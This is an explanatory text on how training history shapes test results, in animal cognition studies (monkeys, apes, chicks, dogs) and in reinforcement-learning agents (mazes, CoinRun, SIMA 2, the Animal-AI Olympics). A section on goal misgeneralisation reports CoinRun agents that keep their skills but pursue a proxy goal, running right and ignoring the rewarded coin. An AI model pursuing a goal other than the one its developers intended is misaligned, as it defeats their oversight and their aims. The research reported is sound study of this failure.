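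### Training that produces a general skill

The pigeons' training gave them separate habits, but training can also produce an ability that works on new problems. Harry Harlow showed this with monkeys in *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949).

Harlow gave eight monkeys a series of 344 problems, each consisting of several trials with a new pair of objects. On each trial, one of the objects covered a piece of food. The same object covered the food throughout a problem, but the two objects swapped sides unpredictably.

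On the first trial of a new problem a monkey could only guess, so the second trial is the informative one. A monkey that learns each problem from scratch, by slowly strengthening a preference, will score little better than 50% on the second trial. A monkey can score 100% if it follows the rule of choosing the same object again when it had food under it and the other object when it didn't. The monkeys' second-trial scores rose from not far above chance in the first problems to well over 90% in the last.

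An observer who saw these monkeys only at the end of their training would have watched them solve new problems after a single try, and might have credited them with insight. Harlow, who had a record of that training, argued that this kind of insight develops from a long history of trial and error, a process he described as learning to learn.

The monkeys succeeded with objects they had never seen before, so training had given them a skill and not just a trained response. But their last problems came from the same source as their first, so their scores don't show how they would do on a different kind of problem.

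### Do apes know what someone else can see?

Controlling what animals have experienced has been especially important in research on *mindreading*, the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, wanting or believing to others. Mental states go together with visible behaviour, so an animal may need only the behaviour to pass a test of mindreading.

*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes a 1990 experiment by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues. A chimpanzee watched one trainer, the Knower, stay in the room while someone put food under one of four cups. The chimpanzee could not see which cup. A second trainer, the Guesser, then came in, and each trainer pointed at a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to choose the cup the Knower pointed at. They might have understood that the Knower had seen the food, or they might have learned to follow whoever had been in the room when the food was hidden.

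The experimenters therefore changed the test so that both trainers stayed in the room, but the Guesser had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees again preferred the Knower's cup. A later analysis found that they had performed at chance in the first five trials. They had apparently learned a new rule during the test, such as choosing the person without a bag. They could learn during the test because it rewarded correct choices, and the total score obscured this learning.

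Many later studies gave the animals no training. In one, a low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go for food when a dominant rival had not watched a human hide it. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue that such results can't show whether chimpanzees reason about what others see and know. The low-ranking animal might reason that the rival was present and facing the food, so he saw it, knows where it is and will go for it. Or it might skip the middle steps and predict that a rival who was present and facing the food will go for it. Both explanations start from the same visible facts and lead to the same prediction, so more controls of the same kind don't help.

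Adapting an earlier suggestion by Heyes, Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test in which the animal's own experience is the only useful clue. Suppose a chimpanzee has tried on two buckets and found that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. She then meets people wearing these buckets for the first time. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on a rule about how people with buckets behave, because she has never seen any before. Povinelli and Vonk required that the cue be arbitrary and that the animal had never seen others behave in connection with it.

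### Two barriers that look the same

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, ran a test of this kind with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. They built two barriers covered in white cloth that looked identical from a distance, but close up an ape could see through only one of them. An experimenter showed 24 apes the see-through barrier and 23 the opaque one, moving food and other objects behind it for about five minutes. The apes had a short reminder on the day of the test.

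All the apes then watched the same video while a device tracked their eyes. A man saw a character in an ape suit put an object in one of two boxes. While the man was behind the barrier, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached towards the middle for six seconds, without favouring either box.

An ape that thought the man had seen nothing should expect him to search the first box. An ape that thought he had seen everything would have no reason to expect either. Kano and colleagues measured this with a score:

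(time looking at the first box − time looking at the second) / (total time looking at both)

The apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked more at the first box than chance would predict (P = 0.019), while those that had learned it was see-through showed no clear preference (P = 0.42). Comparing the two groups gave P = 0.033, so a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if what the apes had learned about the barrier had no effect.

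Both groups saw the man do exactly the same things, so a rule based only on his behaviour in the video would have led them to look at the same place. Heyes had suggested that in a similar study of infants, one group might have been less distracted by the new material and so watched the hidden object more closely. Kano and colleagues checked the eye-tracking data and found no difference between the groups in attention to the object's movements.

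The statistical evidence is modest, though. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box and so had no score. Kano and colleagues also recorded which box each ape looked at first, and the groups did not differ on this measure (P = 0.46). With two independent measures, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. In favour of the result, the opaque group's preference for the first box matches the finding of an earlier study, and it remained when the researchers excluded the three apes that had already taken the corresponding test in that study.

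The result can also be explained without mindreading. The apes might have learned that one barrier blocks the line between an eye and an object, and combined this with a rule that people search for an object where they last had a clear line to it. Kano and colleagues accept this possibility. This explanation requires a more complicated rule than the ones that explained earlier results, because the ape has to apply something it learned from its own viewpoint to someone else's.

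According to the philosopher Halina, the sceptics hold that the usual experiments can't provide evidence of mindreading even in principle. Povinelli later wrote that his earlier optimism about detecting higher-order thought in animals needed "considerable dampening".

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea with 92 pet dogs in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. The dogs explored two tunnels of different colours, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. In the test, they could see only the tunnels from their starting position.

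To check what the dogs had learned, the experimenter first hid and made chopping sounds, and 23 of the 32 dogs in the first experiment went first to the tunnel that would let them watch her. But when she looked down one of the tunnels towards a bucket, the dogs followed her gaze about equally often whether or not she could see the bucket. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal forbidden food, and they showed no preference for the piece that an opaque screen hid from her.

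The check with the chopping sounds makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for the failure in the first experiment. In the second, the dogs may have lacked motivation, since a dog that stole the visible piece first faced no consequences and could usually eat both. The dogs hesitated longer when the experimenter was in the room, so they had not forgotten her. Chimpanzees in an earlier study also gave mixed results. They ignored whether a person's mask was see-through when following her gaze, but preferred to steal food from under a lid that was opaque from her side.

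### Raising chicks in a controlled world

The apes in these studies were adults with years of unrecorded experience. With newly hatched chicks, an experimenter can control nearly everything the animal has seen. Chicks also *imprint*, meaning they become attached to the first prominent object they see and try to stay close to it, so an experimenter can test them without training them to respond for food.

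In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised each chick alone with a small object. The chick got used to rejoining the object when it disappeared behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the chick did not see the object disappear, and then faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant. The chicks consistently went to the only screen that could have hidden the object. Chicks that had never been able to touch or peck the object did as well as the others.

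These chicks had still seen an object go behind a screen and come back. Justin Wood, Tomer Ullman and colleagues removed that experience in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024). They raised chicks in chambers where the birds saw objects only on wall displays. Some chicks grew up in a virtual world where no object ever went behind another. Others saw objects vanish behind a screen and reappear somewhere else thousands of times, as if they had teleported, and never saw an object behave normally. Both groups still searched as if hidden objects stayed where they had gone.

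If the chicks had learned about hidden objects from what they saw, the second group should have learned something false about them. It did not, so the chicks' behaviour must come largely from what evolution built into them before hatching. Controlled rearing therefore rules out individual experience as an explanation, but not evolutionary history, which experimenters cannot vary in the same way.

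Wood's laboratory has also given artificial neural networks the same visual experience as chicks. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks with a single object and tested whether they recognised it from new angles. They then built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around, and trained a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network, on those pictures. The network received no labels and learned by treating pictures that came close together in time as related. Both the chicks and the network recognised the object from new angles.

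The comparison was not perfectly even, because the researchers had to train a simple classifier on labelled pictures to read an answer out of the network, and the chicks had no such help. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these networks need far more visual data than an animal to learn this task.

In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (2024), Manju Garimella and colleagues raised chicks with one object on one background. The chicks later recognised the object on new backgrounds. The researchers also raised artificial chicks under the same conditions, using several different learning algorithms. None of the artificial chicks recognised the object on new backgrounds, because they had learned the object and its background together.

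The chicks' success shows that the visual experience was sufficient for some learner, so a lack of information in the pictures can't explain the machines' failure. The cause must be something else that differed, such as the learning algorithm or what the chicks had inherited. In most comparisons between animals and machines, the two have also learned from different experiences, so a researcher can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of these other differences.

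### Practice with transparent barriers

In a detour task, the subject has to go round an obstacle to reach something it wants. Psychologists often use a transparent obstacle to measure *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back an obvious but useless action, here heading straight for the food. In one common version, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then switches to a transparent cylinder and counts how often the animal bumps into the side.

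Evan MacLean and colleagues used this task in *The evolution of self-control* (2014), which compared 36 species and found that those with larger brains tended to do better. This comparison assumes that the animals differ in self-control, not in how much they know about transparent objects. For example, a captive animal may have lived behind glass, which a wild one may never have encountered.

Jayden van Horik and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* (2018). They raised pheasants under the same conditions and tested each bird with both a transparent cylinder and a transparent barrier. Experience with one improved performance on the other, so the birds had learned something general about transparent obstacles. If both tasks measured the same ability, each bird's scores on them should have been consistent, but they were not. Birds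 that were more persistent in a separate task also made more useless attempts to reach the food.

This makes a single score hard to interpret. An animal that bumps into the plastic may lack self-control, or it may not know that plastic is solid. Practice with transparent objects would address the second possibility, as long as it didn't also teach the detour. An experimenter could give every animal the same amount of practice touching a transparent sheet with no food behind it.

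Povinelli and Henley (2020) see a more general fault in tests of higher-order reasoning. Researchers assume that a task is familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it but unfamiliar enough to require reasoning. Povinelli and Henley argue that there is no principled way to balance the two. Their criticism is strongest where the animal's history is unknown. When experimenters have supplied the history and varied it between groups, as Epstein and colleagues did, they can at least observe which experiences affect performance.

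### How far simple learning can go

Some researchers think that associative learning explains many results that others attribute to planning or reasoning. An associative learner forms links between situations, actions and rewards, without working out what its actions will lead to. Magnus Enquist, Johan Lind and Stefano Ghirlanda set out a mathematical model of this kind of learning in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016).

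Suppose an animal in situation S does action B and then finds itself in situation S′. The model updates two numbers:

change in v(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

change in w(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v is the learned value of doing B in S, and the animal is more likely to choose actions with a higher v. Each situation has an inborn value u, which is high for food, and a learned value w. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between the two equations.

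The learned value w lets the model act as if it were looking ahead. Suppose an animal can pick up a tool and then use it to open a box of food worth 10, with α = 0.5 and all learned values starting at zero. The first time, the animal picks up the tool and stands at the box with it, a situation that has no value yet. Using the tool then brings food, so the value of standing there with the tool rises to 5. The second time, picking up the tool leads to that situation, now worth 5, so the value of picking it up rises to 2.5. With repetition, the animal comes to value picking up the tool even though the food comes later.

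In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Lind used this model to simulate two well-known experiments, one in which apes saved tools for later and one in which ravens chose tools they would need in the future. The simulated animals also chose the useful objects, and the simulations reproduced the main patterns in the results. Lind concluded that neither study rules out associative learning as a complete explanation of its results.

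The simulations show that an animal without foresight could have passed, so passing is weak evidence of foresight, though the apes and ravens may still have had it. To find out, researchers need a test on which animals with foresight would perform differently from animals without it.

Markus Boeckle and colleagues attempted such an experiment in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). A crow saw an apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later it chose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it got access to the apparatus. Different apparatuses needed different tools. A crow that preferred whichever tool had acquired the most value would choose the same one each time. The crows instead chose the right tool for the apparatus they had seen, and passed over tools that had been useful before. A more elaborate associative model might still explain this by linking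 each tool to the sight of its apparatus, so the details of the crows' earlier training matter too.

Associative accounts also have gaps. In the simple form above, the model learns the value of an action only by trying it. The pigeons had never pushed a box towards the banana before the test, so the model does not explain why they started. A fuller model would need a rule for treating the banana like the green spot, and would have to explain why only birds that had learned to peck the banana treated it this way. Cook and Fowler, who favour an explanation based on reward, list this among the most compelling open questions. They propose a test with two places in the arena that have similar histories of reward, only one of them under the banana. If reward history is guiding the birds, they should have trouble deciding where to push the box.

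## Agents trained in one environment and tested in another

Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons in different ways and then gave them all the same test, so they could attribute differences in the results to the training. Beyret and colleagues did much the same with two artificial agents in a small maze experiment.

### Two agents and four kinds of maze

Both agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with identical settings. The first trained only on 2×2 mazes whose details varied at random, so it had encountered regular walls with openings, but only one type of maze. The second trained on a curriculum of arenas with increasing numbers of randomly placed walls. This gave it a wider range of layouts, but nothing like a maze.

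Once both agents had stopped improving, Beyret and colleagues tested them on four types of maze.

| Maze type | Success, trained on 2×2 mazes | Success, trained on random walls | Gap in points | Share of the time limit used when successful (first / second agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 99% | 64% | 35 | 15% / 34% |
| 3×3 | 78% | 70% | 8 | 21% / 26% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% | 2 | 25% / 36% |
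| Circular | 41% | 39% | 2 | 27% / 36% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the average rewards that Beyret and colleagues published. An agent that finds the food earns 2 points minus the share t of the time limit it has used, and an agent that doesn't find it scores −1. With a success rate s, the average reward is R = s(2 − t) − (1 − s), which gives t = 3 − (R + 1)/s.

The first agent outscored the second by 35 points on the mazes it had practised, but by only 2 on scrambled and circular mazes. Its 99% score on 2×2 mazes is therefore a poor guide to how it does on other types. But leaving its training environment may not explain all of its fall from 99% to 41% on circular mazes. The second agent had trained on none of the four types, and it still fell from 64% to 39%, so circular mazes are probably harder. If the extra difficulty lowered both agents' scores by the same 25 points,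 the remaining 33 points of the first agent's fall reflect an advantage it had only on the mazes it had practised.

Beyret and colleagues stress that the second agent's performance dropped much less. A smaller drop is weak evidence of a more general skill, since an agent that scored 39% on everything would show no drop. The second agent did not score higher than the first on any type of maze. The first also seems to have stayed faster in the mazes it solved, although the two agents may have solved different mazes. So the experiment is no evidence that random walls taught navigation better than 2×2 mazes did.

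The evidence is weak. Beyret and colleagues tested only the best of the four agents in each condition, so the results don't show how much agents with the same training would differ. Luck in the test mazes could also produce a gap of 2 points. If two agents each attempted 100 mazes and succeeded in about 40% of them, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be about 7 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 4,800 mazes per agent.

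### When the algorithm and the curriculum both differ

The two agents used the same algorithm, so their scores must have differed because of their training arenas or by chance. Unlike the first agent's arenas, the second agent's had no mazes and got harder in stages, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

A worse problem arises when the algorithm differs too. Two algorithms given the same test normally had the same training tasks as long as everyone trained in the test's own environment, but their training tasks may differ once the environments are separate. In the competition with hidden tasks that Beyret and colleagues organised, for example, entrants could train their agents in any arenas they liked.

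Beyret and colleagues imagine one agent trained with PPO on curriculum A and another trained with Rainbow, a different algorithm, on curriculum B. If the first agent scores higher, this doesn't show that PPO is the better algorithm, because the difference in curriculum may explain the result.

To separate the two causes, a researcher can train each algorithm on each curriculum. Suppose the success rates come out like this (the numbers are invented):

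| | Curriculum A | Curriculum B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 70% | 50% |
| Rainbow | 80% | 60% |

A researcher who had tried only PPO on curriculum A and Rainbow on curriculum B would have seen PPO win by 70% to 60%. In the full table, Rainbow scores 10 points higher than PPO on either curriculum, and curriculum A adds 20 points with either algorithm, so PPO's lead came from its curriculum.

Which algorithm is better can depend on the curriculum. If Rainbow had scored 55% on curriculum A, for example, PPO would be better on A and Rainbow on B. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and only the full design, with all four combinations of algorithm and curriculum, can reveal it.

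This approach requires more training. With five agents per condition to allow for chance, two conditions take 10 training runs, four take 20, and three algorithms on four curricula would take 60. Each algorithm may also need its own settings, and finding them takes further runs.

Another difficulty is that a curriculum that adapts to the agent can give two algorithms different experience. Under Beyret and colleagues' 85% rule for moving up a level, for example, a slower learner would spend longer on the easy arenas. A researcher could avoid this by recording the sequence of arenas that one algorithm went through and giving the other the same sequence.

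### New levels of the same game

A year earlier, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had reported a crossed design on a much larger scale. The researchers criticised the usual practice of training and testing agents in the same environment. They introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so there are always new ones for testing.

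Cobbe and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network and a deeper one on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply of levels. They repeated everything five times. This table shows some of the results as the percentage of levels solved.

| Levels in training | Three-layer network: training levels / new levels | Deeper network: training levels / new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
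| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

Agents that had practised on 100 levels solved nearly all of those but only two-thirds of new ones, so much of what they had learned applied only to the levels they had practised on. In a separate game of random mazes, the gap between training mazes and new ones was still about 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes, and it closed only at around 128,000.

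The choice of network made no difference with 100 training levels but a 17.5-point difference with 4,000, a clear interaction between network and number of training levels. Comparing networks trained on different numbers of levels can therefore be badly misleading. The deeper network did better on new levels at every training size from 500 upwards, but it scored 80.3% after training on 500 levels, while the three-layer network scored 87.6% after training on 16,000. Anyone who had run only those two conditions would have preferred the three-layer network.

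The full design took 90 training runs of 256 million steps each, or about 23 billion steps. The repetitions matter because scores on new levels varied even among agents with the same network and number of training levels. The standard deviation was up to 2.2 points, which is as large as the gaps that remained in Beyret and colleagues' scrambled and circular mazes.

### Moving the coin

The new levels in this test came from the same generator as the training levels, and the coin was always at the far right. An agent that had learned to run right and dodge obstacles would have scored as well as one that had learned to look for coins.

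In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To tell the two apart, they calculate how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal, and how likely if it were following a fixed pattern of moves without a goal, averaging over the possible goals or patterns. In a small grid world where they had moved the goal, a path to its old location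 had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a path on which the agent got stuck, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

An agent that runs to the end of the level might have learned to move right or to find the wall that used to be next to the coin. To distinguish between these explanations, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which fits "move right" but not "find the wall".

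PPO also trains a second component, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall, and the sight of a coin did not clearly change it. The two components had therefore learned to respond to different things, neither of which was the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up quite often, because coins tend to lie along its route. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first score could be mistaken for a partial ability to find coins. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The scores of around 40% in the circular mazes also need a baseline, since a wandering agent would sometimes find the food by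 chance.

Small changes to the training environment changed what agents learned. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original finding and then varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level. An agent trained this way could cope with coins anywhere in a level.

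Sometimes an agent's training doesn't determine the right answer in a test. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both choices are consistent with its training, so it would be odd to count either as a failure. The test is useful because it shows that the agent had come to rely on colour more than shape.

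### Agents in games they have not trained on

By 2025, researchers were keeping whole commercial games out of training. Google DeepMind built an agent called SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that also takes in images. The agent sees the screen, receives an instruction in words and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. The team trained it mainly on recordings of people playing in three research environments and seven commercial games (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025).

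They then tested SIMA 2 in two games from which it had seen no gameplay in this training: ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and Minecraft, where they used 50 types of task from a collection called MineDojo. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10% in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 could complete only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 had some success on 26 types. Its overall success rate can't be calculated from that count.

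For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited video game players who had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. It warns against reading much into the comparison, since people more often ran out of time and the agents more often explored badly.

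ASKA has its own look, menus and rules, but it involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting, as do several of the games SIMA 2 was trained on. One of those, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game. Minecraft looks less like the training games, but there is so much writing and video about it that Gemini's training data certainly included some. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to find out how far the agent could draw on that knowledge. Gemini is less likely to have learned much about ASKA, which came out only in June 2024.

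Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself. Without the gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks across the training environments, and the more capable Gemini Pro at 7.0%. However, the comparison between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 has the confound that Beyret and colleagues described, because SIMA 2 has a different underlying model and also trained on an extra game and on examples of reasoning and dialogue generated by Gemini. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), credits the addition of Gemini with improving generalisation. Training a Gemini model on SIMA 1's data alone and testing it in ASKA would test that claim better.

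The SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in worlds that differed more from the training games, but only as demonstrations, without success rates to compare with those from ASKA and Minecraft. In The Gunk, a dark, story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. A person gave it instructions along the way, so it didn't have to work out the whole plan. It learned from on-screen text which button to hold. In photorealistic worlds generated by another DeepMind system, Genie 3, it could find its way to places people named.

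SIMA 2 later practised in ASKA, with Gemini scoring its attempts. At first it completed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually it completed them all. By then ASKA was part of its training environment, so the later scores are evidence that it can learn, not that it can manage a new game. A similar experiment in Genie 3 kept the training and test environments separate. The agent practised in urban scenes and was tested in natural ones, where it improved on most of the tasks.

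In August 2026 DeepMind was still presenting SIMA 2 as its general game-playing agent. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) mentions no successor, but it describes plans for research in EVE Frontier, a game whose rules can change. Such a game could test whether an agent can handle new mechanics as well as new scenery.

Other recent work varies in steps how much the tests differ from training, as Beyret and colleagues did with their mazes. *Odysseus* (2026) trained an agent on five levels of Super Mario Land. It then tested the agent from 50 hand-picked starting situations in those levels, from 50 in the game's other five levels, and finally on all 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. The paper reports clear signs of generalisation to the new levels and the new game. But both games mostly reward running to the right and jumping over things, so success in the new game is still linked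 to that habit, as it was in the new CoinRun levels.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that beat new human players at two browser games it hadn't trained on, one about jumping and one about flying an aeroplane. Because the model was slow to respond, its developers paused the games while it chose its actions. That removed the time pressure a person faces at normal speed, so the win is weak evidence that the agent plays such games better than a beginner. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also finds that game results are sensitive to the harness, the software around a model that formats its input and passes on its actions. A game test therefore evaluates the harness together with the algorithm and curriculum.

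The word "unseen" can mean only that an environment was left out of the first stage of training. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, covering the on-screen display of the player's controller so that the model couldn't use it as a shortcut. They left one game out, then trained the model further on that game and compared it with a model trained only on that game. The earlier training improved task completion by 10% on average and by up to 52% for some types of task. These are relative gains, so a rise from 25% to 38% would count as 52%. The comparison shows that training on other games helps a model learn a new one, but it doesn't measure how well the model would play the new game without any practice.

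Magne and colleagues also tested the model without further training on any particular game. It did about as well in games that generate fresh levels as in games with fixed layouts, which it might have memorised. This is some evidence that memorised layouts do not explain its successes. But with only 15 attempts per game, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### When the new environment is the obstacle

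An agent that fails in a new environment may lack the skill being tested, or it may be unable to interpret what it sees. SIMA 1's training games included campfires, but it struggled to find one in ASKA, where they look different. The SIMA Team suspect that its poor results in Minecraft came partly from the game's abstract, blocky appearance and partly from a lack of knowledge about Minecraft. SIMA 1's vocabulary was also limited to the words in its training instructions, so an unfamiliar word could have made it fail a task it had the skill to do.

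An agent's behaviour while failing can help to distinguish these explanations. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin but kept dodging obstacles, so moving the coin had not disrupted their vision or control in general. If an agent just spins on the spot in a new game, its failure is much harder to interpret.

A researcher can also change a maze's appearance and layout separately. Suppose an agent finds the food in 95% of familiar mazes, 90% of new layouts with familiar walls, and 40% of familiar layouts with walls of a new colour. The new colour is the main obstacle, so a low score in a maze with both changes would be poor evidence that the agent can't navigate.

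How closely the test should match an agent's training depends on what its makers claim. If they claim only that it can find its way around their own arena, they can reasonably ask that it be tested with the walls it was trained with. If they claim that it can find its way in any game, coping with unfamiliar walls is part of the skill being tested.

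## Hidden test batteries built from animal experiments

A few types of maze can show how well an agent finds its way outside its training environment, but not whether it can remember hidden food or push a box out of the way. To test such a range of skills, researchers need a *test battery*, a set of different tasks given to the same subject to build a profile of its abilities. Psychologists have had the Primate Cognition Test Battery for apes and other primates since 2007. In 2019 the makers of the Animal-AI arena built a battery for artificial agents and kept its contents secret so that nobody could train agents on them.

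### The rules of the Animal-AI Olympics

The battery was the test in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that Crosby, Beyret and colleagues describe in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020). Sixty teams had four months to train an agent. They received the arena and its objects and could build whatever training tasks they liked. They knew that the tests came from problems animals can solve, but the organisers told them little else about them. Teams submitted their agents to a private server and learned only how many tests each agent had passed.

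The battery had 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions, for a total of 900 tests. The same trained agent had to take them all, so a team could not train a separate agent for each kind of task. Each test had a time limit and a pass mark. The organisers usually set the mark so that an agent passed if it collected as much food as possible in the time.

In many animal experiments, the experimenter ends the trial as soon as the animal has chosen. No experimenter could intervene in the simulated arena, so in tests based on these experiments the agent started on a raised platform. It could drop off either side but could not climb back up, which made its first choice final.

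Because the tests were hidden, agents could not practise on the test items themselves, but they could have practised on very similar tasks. The animal experiments behind the tests are published, so a team that expected a radial maze could build a hundred of them for training. Teams could also submit several versions of an agent and keep the one that passed the most tests.

### Scores beside a rule that follows colour

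The organisers wrote a baseline agent by hand, with no learning involved. It added up the colours of food and of harmful objects in the left and right halves of its camera image, then steered towards the food and away from the harmful objects. The table gives the percentage of tests passed in each of the 12 categories. The last two columns cover only entrants that passed more tests in total than the baseline. The best scores in different rows may belong to different entrants.

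| Category | What the agent has to do | Tests | Baseline | Average entrant | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Deal with one kind of object at a time | 162 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 69 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | Go round an obstacle to reach food | 45 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | Collect food without revisiting arms | 54 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
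| Spatial elimination | Work out the only place where unseen food can be | 27 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | Leave one reward until a better one arrives | 30 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | Get food that falls or rests on something | 27 | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 90 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 90 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
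| Tool use | Move objects to get at food | 126 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Weak generalisation | Do earlier tasks with new colours or surprises | 90 | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | Do earlier tasks while the lights go off | 90 | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

With each category weighted by its number of tests, the baseline passed about 28% of the whole battery. A total score of 28% is therefore not evidence of any skill beyond steering towards the right colours.

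Passing a numerosity test can be weak evidence of a sense of number. More food usually fills more of the picture with yellow, so an agent without a sense of number can often find the larger amount by heading for the yellower side. Suppose an agent with a good sense of number would pass 95% of these tests (an invented figure). Taking 41.1% as the pass rate for an agent without one, the likelihood ratio of a single pass is 0.95/0.411, or about 2.3. A researcher who started at even odds would then put the probability that the agent has a good sense of number at 70%.

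The results for the whole category are more informative, and they are evidence against the entrants having a sense of number. On this assumption, an agent with that ability should pass about 85 of the 90 tests, and the best entrant passed 45. Luck could explain even its small lead over the baseline. An entrant with a 41.1% chance of passing each test would pass 45 or more about 5% of the time, and among 20 such entrants, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one did so. This calculation treats the tests as independent, but they are three versions of each task, which makes lucky scores even more likely. Guessing would also do well here, since an agent that drops off a platform at random picks the better of two sides half the time.

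A researcher could learn more from the same data by scoring entrants only on the 53 numerosity tests that the baseline failed. Adding tests in which the larger number of pieces covers the smaller area would be even better, because an agent that follows colour would then go the wrong way.

The detour tests used barriers and transparent cylinders like those in the animal experiments. The baseline never passed, because it steered straight at the food. Entrants that did pass, up to 31.1% of the time, must have done something other than steer towards food colours. But they could have followed another rule, such as turning whenever they got stuck. Similarly, an agent that habitually looks behind walls will sometimes find hidden food without remembering where it went. A baseline score of zero therefore rules out only the baseline's own strategy as an explanation for an entrant's success.

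Even the easiest of the 126 tool-use tests required the agent to move something, and the best entrant passed 12. Crosby and colleagues had intended many of the tests as long-term challenges. They found that the best agents seldom passed all versions of a task, except in the introductory tests and the mazes. An agent that passes one version but fails another with a slightly different starting position probably doesn't have a reliable solution.

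The winning entry, by Denys Makoviichuk, shows why a record of an agent's training helps in interpreting such scores. He designed training arenas by hand, trained an agent with PPO, watched how it behaved in his own tests, and then adjusted the arenas and rewards. He added a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps. When this agent climbs a ramp and finds food at the top, it may have worked out that the ramp leads to the food, or it may have climbed only because training rewarded it for moving upwards. Testing a second agent trained without that reward would help to distinguish these explanations.

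Crosby and colleagues also measured how general each agent was, using the average of its category scores, leaving out the introductory tests, and the standard deviation between categories. An agent with an average of 0.4 has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49, if it passes everything in 40% of the categories and nothing in the others, and of zero if it scores 40% in every category. Only the two best entrants had a smaller spread than the organisers' yardstick for a fairly general agent. But the baseline also fell very close to that yardstick, so an even profile suggests a wide range of skills only if the average is also high.

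### Food too high to notice

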